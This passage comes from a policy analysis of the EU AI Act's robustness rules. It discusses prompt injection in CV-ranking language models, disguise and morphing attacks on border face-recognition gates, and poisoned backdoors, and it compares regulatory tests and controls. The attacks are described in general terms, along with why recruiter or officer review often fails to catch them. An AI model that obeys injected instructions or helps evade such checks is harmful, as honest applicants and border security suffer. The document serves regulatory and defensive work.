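Many providers would point to the recruiter as the final safeguard. The European Commission's draft guidelines class a ranking tool as high-risk even though its users may review and override its recommendations, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. Whether the recruiter can detect an attack depends on what she sees. If she sees only names in ranked order, she has nothing to check the order against. She can approve it or change it arbitrarily, but she can't tell that it is wrong, so c remains 1.

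If she reads the 20 shortlisted CVs, she will notice an applicant who plainly lacks the qualifications and can replace him with number 21, which largely repairs the harm. But she probably won't notice a reasonably qualified applicant who cheated his way from 90th place to fifth, and she won't see the CV of the honest applicant he pushed off the list. If 300 people applied and she also reads 15 of the 280 rejected CVs at random, she has only about a 5% chance of seeing that one. Such samples are useful for estimating how often the ranking goes wrong over many vacancies, but they rarely help a particular applicant.

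She could check the ranking effectively by reading all 300 CVs before looking at it, but the employer bought the software to avoid that work. Step 3 of the JRC's argument is therefore very hard to defend at present for a product that ranks open applications with a language model.

### Face verification at a border

An automatic border gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph stored in the passport's chip. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, this is verification, not remote biometric identification, and the high-risk category for border control excludes the verification of travel documents. If the guidelines don't change, Article 15 probably doesn't apply to a gate that only makes this comparison, even if the gate is easy to fool.

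A gate that also compares the traveller's face with a criminal database is high-risk under the draft. The Commission calls this remote identification, which by definition happens without the person's active involvement. That is not entirely consistent with another part of the document, which counts people who knowingly step in front of a camera as actively involved, even if the software compares them with a list of terrorism suspects. The inconsistency probably makes no difference at a border, because the draft separately classes live face recognition against connected systems as high-risk there.

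The attacker supplies the input at both kinds of gate. An impostor with somebody else's passport has to resemble its owner, while a wanted man has to avoid resembling his picture in the database. If the wanted man travels on his own passport, the two checks reinforce each other, because a disguise that hides him from the database may also stop him matching his passport. But if he uses the passport of somebody who looks like him, a disguise that makes him look more like its owner may defeat both.

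Evasion is therefore the main attack, although a poisoned component could also contain a backdoor that accepts anyone wearing a certain pattern. A provider can train the face matcher on disguised faces. The border authority can add safeguards outside the matcher by controlling the lighting, making travellers take off their glasses and having an officer watch the gates. Software that detects masks and other fake faces can also help, but it makes errors and may itself be high-risk under the draft.

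The digital signature on the passport chip proves that the issuing state stored the photograph, but not that the photograph shows only one person. Somebody may have sent the passport office a blend of two faces so that both people match it. The gate's provider can't prevent this, but a passport office can, by taking the photographs itself.

A border gate has one great advantage over CV-sorting software, which is that failure is expensive for the attacker. Suppose a disguise fools the gate in 20% of attempts, the gate sends everyone it rejects to an officer, and she catches 90% of the impostors she sees. An impostor then gets through with a probability of

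0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

If a gang sends five impostors and their chances are independent, there is still an 81% chance that at least one gets in. But the authorities catch between three and four of them on average, so the gang can't keep experimenting with as little loss as job applicants can.

On the same figures, 28% of impostors get through when the gate is used, but only 10% would if every impostor had to face the officer. Whether 28% is acceptable depends on how many impostors try. The authority can lower this share by having officers check some of the travellers the gate accepts.

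The officer can't help when the database search misses somebody, because the software alerts her only if it finds a match. A wanted man it fails to recognise passes the search without any human check. The JRC's argument is therefore reasonable for passport checks at a supervised gate, but much weaker for the database search, which is the function that brings the gate under Article 15.

### Narrowing the purpose or withholding the system

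The JRC's argument holds if attackers have little access to the system's input, or if someone can check the output against evidence the attacker didn't supply. A radiologist can check it against the X-ray and a bank can check it against tax records, but a recruiter with a ranked list has no such evidence. A provider that can't meet either condition can still change the product's intended purpose.

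The provider defines a system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, that purpose decides whether the system falls under one of the uses in Annex III, and adding a human reviewer doesn't change it. The maker of the CV-sorting software could narrow the purpose in several ways:

- **No evaluation.** The software converts CVs into a common format and sorts degrees into standard categories, without weighing them. The Commission regards this as a preparatory task, which can be exempt from the high-risk rules if the system doesn't profile people. A hidden instruction to rank an applicant first has no ranking to influence.
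- **Extraction only.** The language model fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience, and a written rule ranks the applicants. A manipulated CV can then falsify a field, which is no worse than lying on a CV, and a recruiter can compare the field with the text. The product probably remains high-risk, because the fields feed a ranking.
- **Internal promotions.** The software ranks only existing employees, using the employer's own records. This is still a high-risk use, but the employer controls most of the input and knows everyone who could try to cheat.

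Only the first of these takes the product out of the high-risk class. A credit-scoring provider, for example, could limit its software to assessing companies. The draft guidelines put such software outside the high-risk rules if it doesn't assess people's personal finances. Article 15 would no longer apply, but the model would be as easy to fool as before. The extraction design and the limit to internal promotions make an attack less useful or less likely, but the requirement still applies.

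The system's design must also match the narrower purpose. If the manual forbids shortlisting but the screen sorts applicants by score, employers will use the scores for shortlisting. The European Commission similarly says in a footnote that software for comparing tenders from self-employed people stays outside the high-risk class only if its use doesn't amount to selecting the person instead of the proposal. The Act also requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse, so a provider should remove the sorting function.

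Narrowing is hardest for AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on a tacit assumption that a system can be meaningfully bounded at deployment, and that this assumption is harder to sustain for agents. A recruitment agent, for example, might search the web for candidates, read their pages and write to them. Anyone who can publish a web page can feed it input, and a successful attack could do much worse than produce a bad ranking, for instance by making the agent send one applicant's data to another. The provider can remove the agent's web access or e-mail account, but each removal takes away something the customer wants. If the agent is useful only with all of its tools, and no available checks make the remaining risk acceptable, the provider should not sell it for this purpose. Such an agent is a plausible present-day example of the JRC's exception for emerging technologies.

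Many employers who can't buy a language-model screener would use keyword filters rather than read every CV themselves. An applicant can beat these filters by copying phrases from the job advertisement. A provider could fairly argue that its product is no easier to manipulate than the filter it replaces. To support this, it would need to have the same testers attack both systems, and to count how many honest applicants lose their places in the attacks on each.

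## How regulators could define adequate measures

The maker of the CV-sorting software had to set its own limit of 2% for successful attacks, and an inspector could still reject that figure after the product was on sale. Regulators could instead state beforehand what counts as adequate. They have five main options: a pass mark on a named test, a list of baseline controls, a documented process, independent testing before sale, and limits on use where no adequate defence exists.

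Regulators can compare ways of defining adequate measures by asking whether an authority can verify compliance, whether a provider can pass without being secure, whether the rule keeps pace with new attacks, and whether a small firm can afford to comply.

### A pass mark on a named test

Some companies let new customers prove their identity with a selfie, which software compares with the photograph on an identity document. A fraudster can hold up a picture or video of the victim, or wear a mask of the victim's face. This is a presentation attack, one of the few forms of evasion with an agreed test.

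ISO's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) is the second edition of the international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3. It covers how to run and report a test, and it classifies the known attacks. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) builds on that standard and adds pass marks. The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that certifies sign-in and identity products. For selfie software, its test works like this:

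1. An accredited laboratory chooses 14 kinds of fake. Six are so simple that a layperson can make them within a day, such as a photo on a phone screen. The other eight may take a skilled person up to a week, such as a paper mask or a video of a blinking face.
2. The laboratory makes one fake of each kind for each of 15 volunteers, 210 in total.
3. It tries each fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per kind and 2,100 overall.
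4. The software passes if it accepts at most 7% of the attempts with each kind of fake (10 out of 150) and at most 4% of all attempts (84 out of 2,100).

The software must also reject no more than 5% or 7% of honest users, depending on the type of certification. Otherwise, software that rejected everybody would get a perfect score.

Engineers could agree on this test because the class of attacks has clear limits. ISO's standard covers only attacks at the capture device, so the attacker has to show something to a camera. Testers can group these objects by how they're made and rank them by the time, skill and equipment they require. The result is easy to score because the software either accepts a fake or doesn't. The pass mark also applies to the whole product, so vendors didn't have to agree on a defence.

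They didn't need a perfect defence either, because the industry had agreed on how much failure to tolerate. In presentation slides, FIDO Alliance (2025) described detecting such fakes as "still not a solved problem".

Prompt injection has no such limits. A laboratory could collect 14 kinds of manipulative sentence, but an attacker could write a new kind in minutes and try it for free.

An authority can easily verify a pass mark if it trusts the laboratory, but a product can pass and still be easy to fool. The test leaves out attacks that take experts more than a week, such as silicone masks. The laboratory also has to send the vendor its recipes well in advance, so the vendor can train its software on the fakes used in the test, though four of the eight harder kinds must be tailored to the product, which makes the test partly adaptive. If exactly 10 of 150 attempts succeed (about 7%), the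 true rate could be as high as 11% with 95% confidence, and higher if attempts with the same mask tend to succeed together. The rules allow a user five tries, so at 7% per try an attacker would get through about 30% of the time if the tries were independent.

A fraudster can also bypass the camera and feed a fake video straight into the software. ISO's standard excludes this attack. The FIDO Alliance only requires the vendor to document its protections and the laboratory to check the documentation, although later versions of the requirements may include attempts to break in.

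Pass marks can stay current only if somebody keeps revising them, and these have changed often. A January 2018 draft for sign-in devices allowed any one kind of fake to succeed up to 50% of the time, and most kinds up to 20%. The FIDO Alliance cut the limit to 7% in 2020, added a lower tier with a 15% limit in 2021 and included deepfake videos in 2023. Limits for selfie software followed in 2024.

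Cost is a bigger problem for small firms. ISO charges only CHF 181 for its standard, but FIDO certification requires at least 10,000 test verifications, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program*.

Most of the certified products probably fall outside Article 15, because the Act's biometric category excludes software that only confirms a claimed identity. The method could still be used for high-risk face recognition.

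### A list of baseline controls

Regulators could instead list precautions that every provider must take. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is such a list. ETSI, one of the three European standards organisations alongside CEN and CENELEC, adopted the current version on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

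The document has 13 principles, which cover everything from design to the disposal of old models. They would require the maker of the CV-sorting software to record where its public training data came from, so that it can later check for poisoned pages. The maker would also have to re-run evaluations on any ready-made model it uses, give the system only the permissions it needs, and publish a policy for outsiders who want to report a weakness. An inspector can check all of this from records, and a small firm can do most of it without specialists.

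The ETSI requirement closest to Article 15 is much vaguer. Developers must ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but ETSI gives no metric or pass mark for this. ETSI also requires security testing before release but only recommends independent testers. A company could therefore implement every control that an inspector can easily check and still sell software that an applicant can manipulate with one sentence.

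ETSI also lets the organisation that runs a system choose its controls partly by cost and its own tolerance for risk. This makes sense when a company is protecting its own data, but it fits the AI Act badly. If an employer tolerates manipulated rankings of job applicants, the harm falls on the honest applicants.

One provision requires developers to tell the organisation that runs a system about any threat they can't resolve, and requires that organisation to tell its users. This is useful even against attacks that nobody can stop. For example, an employer that knows its CV-screening system is vulnerable to prompt injection can at least have its recruiters read more CVs themselves.

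General controls like these go out of date slowly, and ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess whether a system follows them. But the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), its entry in the catalogue of the Estonian standards body EVS, lists no related EU directive or regulation.

### A documented process

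A process rule lets the provider choose its defences but prescribes how it must choose, test and justify them. NIST is developing a voluntary guide of this type. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) was published as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and was open for comment until 30 January 2026. In mid-2026, the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

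The guide builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of results that an organisation should achieve, such as knowing its vulnerabilities. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft guide suggests what to consider for these results in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. Only the first area corresponds to Article 15.

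The draft helps organisations ask the right questions but sets no standard they could fail. A binding process rule would have to go further and require the provider to name the likely attackers, hire testers who know the defence and adapt their attacks to it, report every attack that worked, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

An authority can verify that these steps took place much more easily than it can judge their quality. Buscemi and colleagues similarly distinguish controls, which make a provider accountable, from tests, which provide evidence of how the system behaves. Under a process rule, a provider could document many controls but run only one weak test.

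Authorities could ask for a figure that makes a weak search easier to spot. Suppose the testers record 40 successful attacks on the CV-sorting software and sort them by technique. Twelve of the attacks used a technique that worked only once. A standard statistical estimate, the Good–Turing estimate, then gives the chance that the next success will use a technique nobody has seen yet:

12 / 40 = 30%

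A provider with this result has stopped testing too early. If only one of the 40 attacks had used a technique that worked only once, the figure would be 2.5%, and the search would look much more complete. The estimate is reliable only if later attackers resemble the testers, so a low figure doesn't prove that the software is secure.

A process rule adapts well to new attacks because it doesn't name specific ones. Small firms can manage the paperwork but may not be able to afford skilled testers.

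### Independent testing before marketing

Testing by outsiders reduces the temptation to test weakly. The FIDO Alliance has detailed rules to keep its laboratories independent. If a product is only software, the vendor hands over a sealed copy, which the laboratory alone controls during the test. The vendor may not keep the test images. The laboratory logs every interaction and must show the log to the FIDO Alliance on request, but not to the vendor. The alliance also approves the fakes and checks that different laboratories use comparable ones, so a vendor can't easily find a lenient test.

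The public learns less, because the laboratory may give its report only to the vendor and the alliance, and only the vendor may pass it on. A regulator that copied this system should at least require a public summary listing the attacks tested and their success rates.

In July 2026, the European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* announced more EU capacity to evaluate AI models before they reach the market, and a secure platform where organisations in critical sectors can test AI. The sectors it names include health, finance and public administration, so hospitals and banks could benefit, but it doesn't mention recruitment. A model that does well in an evaluation can still be easy to manipulate in a particular product, because the attacker's opportunities depend on what the product accepts as input.

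Independent testing also doesn't define adequacy. If a laboratory reports that 5 out of 500 attacks succeeded, somebody still has to decide whether that is good enough. Notified bodies already face this problem with biometric systems. Testing works best with a pass mark or, where nobody can set one, a justified limit that the provider must state before the test.

### Limits on use

Where no adequate defence exists, regulators can restrict what a system may do. The AI Act already bans the police, for example, from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or averting a terrorist threat. Parliament and the Council adopted this ban to protect fundamental rights, not because the software is easy to fool. But Teichmann reads the Act's bans as covering risks that no reasonable mitigation could make acceptable, and that reasoning also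 applies to some attacks.

A regulator could, for instance, allow a language model to rank job applications from the public only if a recruiter reads every CV before seeing the ranking. The model would be just as easy to manipulate, but manipulation would do much less harm. The rule wouldn't need updating whenever somebody found new wording that manipulates the model.

An authority can check the product's design and manual, but it can't easily watch what recruiters do in thousands of offices. A small firm can follow the limit without spending much, but it may lose most of its customers by doing so.

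A limit can also become unnecessary if researchers invent a reliable defence. A provider that adopts the defence should then be able to sell its product, so regulators could write the rule to exempt any provider that passes a stated test from the limit.

Regulators would still have to decide when a defence is poor enough to justify a limit. Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as lost privacy or bias. Engineers can measure how often an attack succeeds, but it is a political question how many honest applicants losing an interview because of it would be acceptable.

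### Comparing the options

| Option | Can an authority verify it? | Can a provider pass without being secure? | Does it keep pace? | Can a small firm afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Yes, from a laboratory report | Yes, if attackers use untested methods | Only with regular revision | Hardly, without shared laboratories |
| Baseline controls | Yes, mostly from records | Yes, easily | Fairly well | Yes |
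| Documented process | The steps, but not easily their quality | Yes, with weak testers | Yes, if the provider repeats it | The paperwork, but perhaps not the testers |
| Independent testing | Yes, if the laboratory is trustworthy | Less easily | Only with new tests | Often not |
| Limits on use | The design, but not easily the customers' conduct | Yes, but attacks do less harm | Yes | Yes, but it may lose customers |

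A provider can pass under any one of these options without being secure, so regulators have to combine them, and the best combination depends mainly on the attack. A pass mark works if testers can list the main forms an attack may take and attackers have to spend time or money on each new form. Fake faces meet both conditions, but prompt injection meets neither. For prompt injection, a regulator would do better to require adaptive testing by outsiders and restrict uses in which nobody can check the result. Baseline controls are cheap enough to require of every provider, but a provider shouldn't be able to rely on them alone.

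### Proposals from researchers

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* recommends that standards and Commission guidelines do four things:

- identify the technical requirements behind the Act's vague terms
- define the required level of robustness and cybersecurity
- set out how to evaluate a system and its components
- deal with matters that Article 15 leaves out, such as organisational measures for cybersecurity

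Nolte and colleagues also want rules on how providers choose their metrics, because some metrics can make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose X-ray software analyses 1,000 images, 50 of which show a fracture. It finds all 50 and raises ten false alarms, so it is right about 990 images. An attack then makes it miss 25 of the fractures. Its accuracy falls only from 99% to 96.5%, but the share of fractures it finds falls from 100% to 50%.

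The word "consistently" in Article 15(1) also lacks such guidance. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a provider could measure how much accuracy or robustness varies over time, but they note that some variation is unavoidable and that how much is tolerable depends on the context. They leave specific thresholds to later research, so regulators can use their proposals as a list of questions to answer.

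*Lost in Vagueness*, by Tamponi and colleagues, discusses the role of standards in more detail and compares two studies of image classifiers that look for disease. One team tested a kidney cancer classifier against six attacks, each at three strengths. The other trained a classifier on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones, to see whether it still recognised signs of tuberculosis. The teams used the same general type of model and the same measure of performance, but their tests had almost nothing in common. A single general standard would have to cover both kinds of test or be too vague to guide either.

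Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose several layers. A general standard would define terms and principles. Standards for particular fields, such as medical imaging, would list the relevant disturbances, their causes and possible countermeasures. A repository run by the European standards organisations would collect current tests, benchmarks and good practices. Providers could propose new methods, which would have no official status until the organisations adopted them.

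This is a sensible way to organise the work, but it has a weakness when applied to attacks. The tuberculosis team could reasonably concentrate on differences between hospitals, but a provider under Article 15 also has to consider attackers. If the provider decides for itself which disturbances are relevant to its field, it may leave out the ones its system can't withstand. The field-specific lists would therefore have to include some compulsory attacks. Somebody would also have to vet what providers submit, because they have a commercial interest in presenting their own methods as good practice.

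### Detailed rules age and vague ones shift the decision

The case against detailed standards is that they go out of date. Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. A provider could then get a presumption of conformity for passing a test that attackers have long known how to beat. Worse, it would have little reason to spend money on anything the test doesn't measure.

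The argument against vague standards is that they let the provider decide what is adequate. Tamponi and colleagues expect this to lead to superficial compliance. For example, one company could read ETSI's requirement to withstand attacks as calling for months of testing by outsiders, while another could read it as calling for an afternoon with a free tool.

The two objections apply to different parts of a rule, so regulators don't have to accept one problem to avoid the other. The principle that testers must know the defence and adapt to it has held since at least 2017, while the list of attacks worth trying changes every year. A standard could set the parts that change slowly, such as what testers must know, how they count a success and how many attempts they need. A shorter document, revised on a fixed date, could contain the attacks and pass marks.

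Even precise rules need careful drafting. One clause of the FIDO Alliance's requirements calls for fewer than 4% of all attacks to succeed, but a note allows 84 out of 2,100, which is exactly 4%. An industry body can correct this kind of error in the next version of its requirements. For a harmonised standard, the correction would have to go through the committee and the Commission before providers could rely on it.

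### The legal instruments

Commission guidelines are the quickest instrument. Under Article 96 of the Act, the Commission must write guidelines on how to apply the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, but its 2026 drafts leave these requirements for later. Guidelines don't bind courts, but they could settle several disputes without new technology. For example, the Commission could state that a robustness score counts only if the testers adapted their attacks to the defence, or that "unauthorised third parties" includes a job applicant who manipulates hiring software through its ordinary upload form.

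Common specifications under Article 41, which the Commission adopts itself, are stronger because they carry a presumption of conformity. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission may adopt them only if the standards process has failed in some way, for instance because the standards bodies missed their deadline, and no suitable standard is likely within a reasonable time. CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines, but in February 2026 the Commission was not planning to adopt any common specifications. If it did, it would face the same technical gaps as the standards committee. It could write a pass mark for disguised faces today, but not a credible one for prompt injection.

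Regulatory sandboxes under Article 57 could supply some of the missing evidence. In a sandbox, a national authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system under realistic conditions. The provider receives a report at the end, which authorities and notified bodies should take into account in the provider's favour. This would suit a small firm with an untested defence against manipulated CVs, and the authority would see how often attacks succeed on a real product. Tamponi and colleagues caution that one general sandbox per country can hardly meet the needs of every sector, and they recommend specialised ones.

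Revising the standards is slower but has the most lasting effect. With each new version, CEN and CENELEC's committee could add pass marks for one attack at a time. The EU's 2026 amendment to the Act created another opportunity. When the Commission writes the corresponding requirements for machinery, it could make them more specific than Article 15, because they will apply to only one kind of product.

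Market surveillance authorities can also act without new rules. Article 82 of the Act allows them to demand measures against a system that meets all the requirements but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They can therefore limit a dangerous use before the standards address it, but only case by case.

### An illustrative rule for a border gate

The following example rule combines all five options to address one evasion risk. No authority has proposed it, and its numbers rest on invented assumptions. It applies to a border gate that searches a database of wanted people for each traveller's face. The risk is that a wanted man disguises himself, the search misses him, and no officer checks him.

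| Element | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Attacks covered | Anything a traveller can wear or apply to his face, if a skilled person can prepare it within a week |
| Baseline controls | The provider logs the gate's decisions, protects the database and tells the border authority about weaknesses it can't fix |
| Evidence | An accredited laboratory enters 100 volunteers in a test database. Each goes through the gate once in each of eight kinds of disguise. Testers who know how the software works design four of the eight. The provider documents which attacks it left out and why |
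| Acceptance criterion | With each kind of disguise, at most 4 of the 100 volunteers get through without an alert or a referral to an officer. The gate wrongly refers at most 1% of ordinary travellers |
| Limit on use | Until the system meets the criterion, the border authority may use the search only where an officer looks at every traveller |
| Review date | 2 December 2028, or earlier if the provider retrains the model, researchers publish a new kind of disguise, or police find a wanted person whom the gate missed |

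If at most 4 of 100 volunteers get through, the authority can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of similar attempts with that kind of disguise would succeed. If 20 wanted people a year tried the gate in disguise, fewer than two would get past the search on average, and the passport check might still stop some of them. The limit on wrong referrals allows 2,000 a year if there are 200,000 travellers, or between five and six a day, which a small team of officers could handle.

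Good products can fail this criterion by chance if the regulator requires too few volunteers. If 3% of attempts succeed with every kind of disguise, the system has an 82% chance of passing each of the eight tests, but only about a 20% chance of passing them all. It needs a true rate of around 1% to pass reliably. With 300 volunteers, the limit for each kind could rise to 21 successes at the same level of confidence, and the system with a 3% rate would almost certainly pass. But the laboratory would have to arrange 2,400 disguised passages instead of 800.

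Under the rule, an inspector could check the result from the laboratory's records, and the provider would know before building the system what it had to achieve. The rule would not make the gate secure, because someone may invent a ninth kind of disguise, and an expert with more than a week to prepare may do better than any of the testers. The first risk is why new research triggers an early review.
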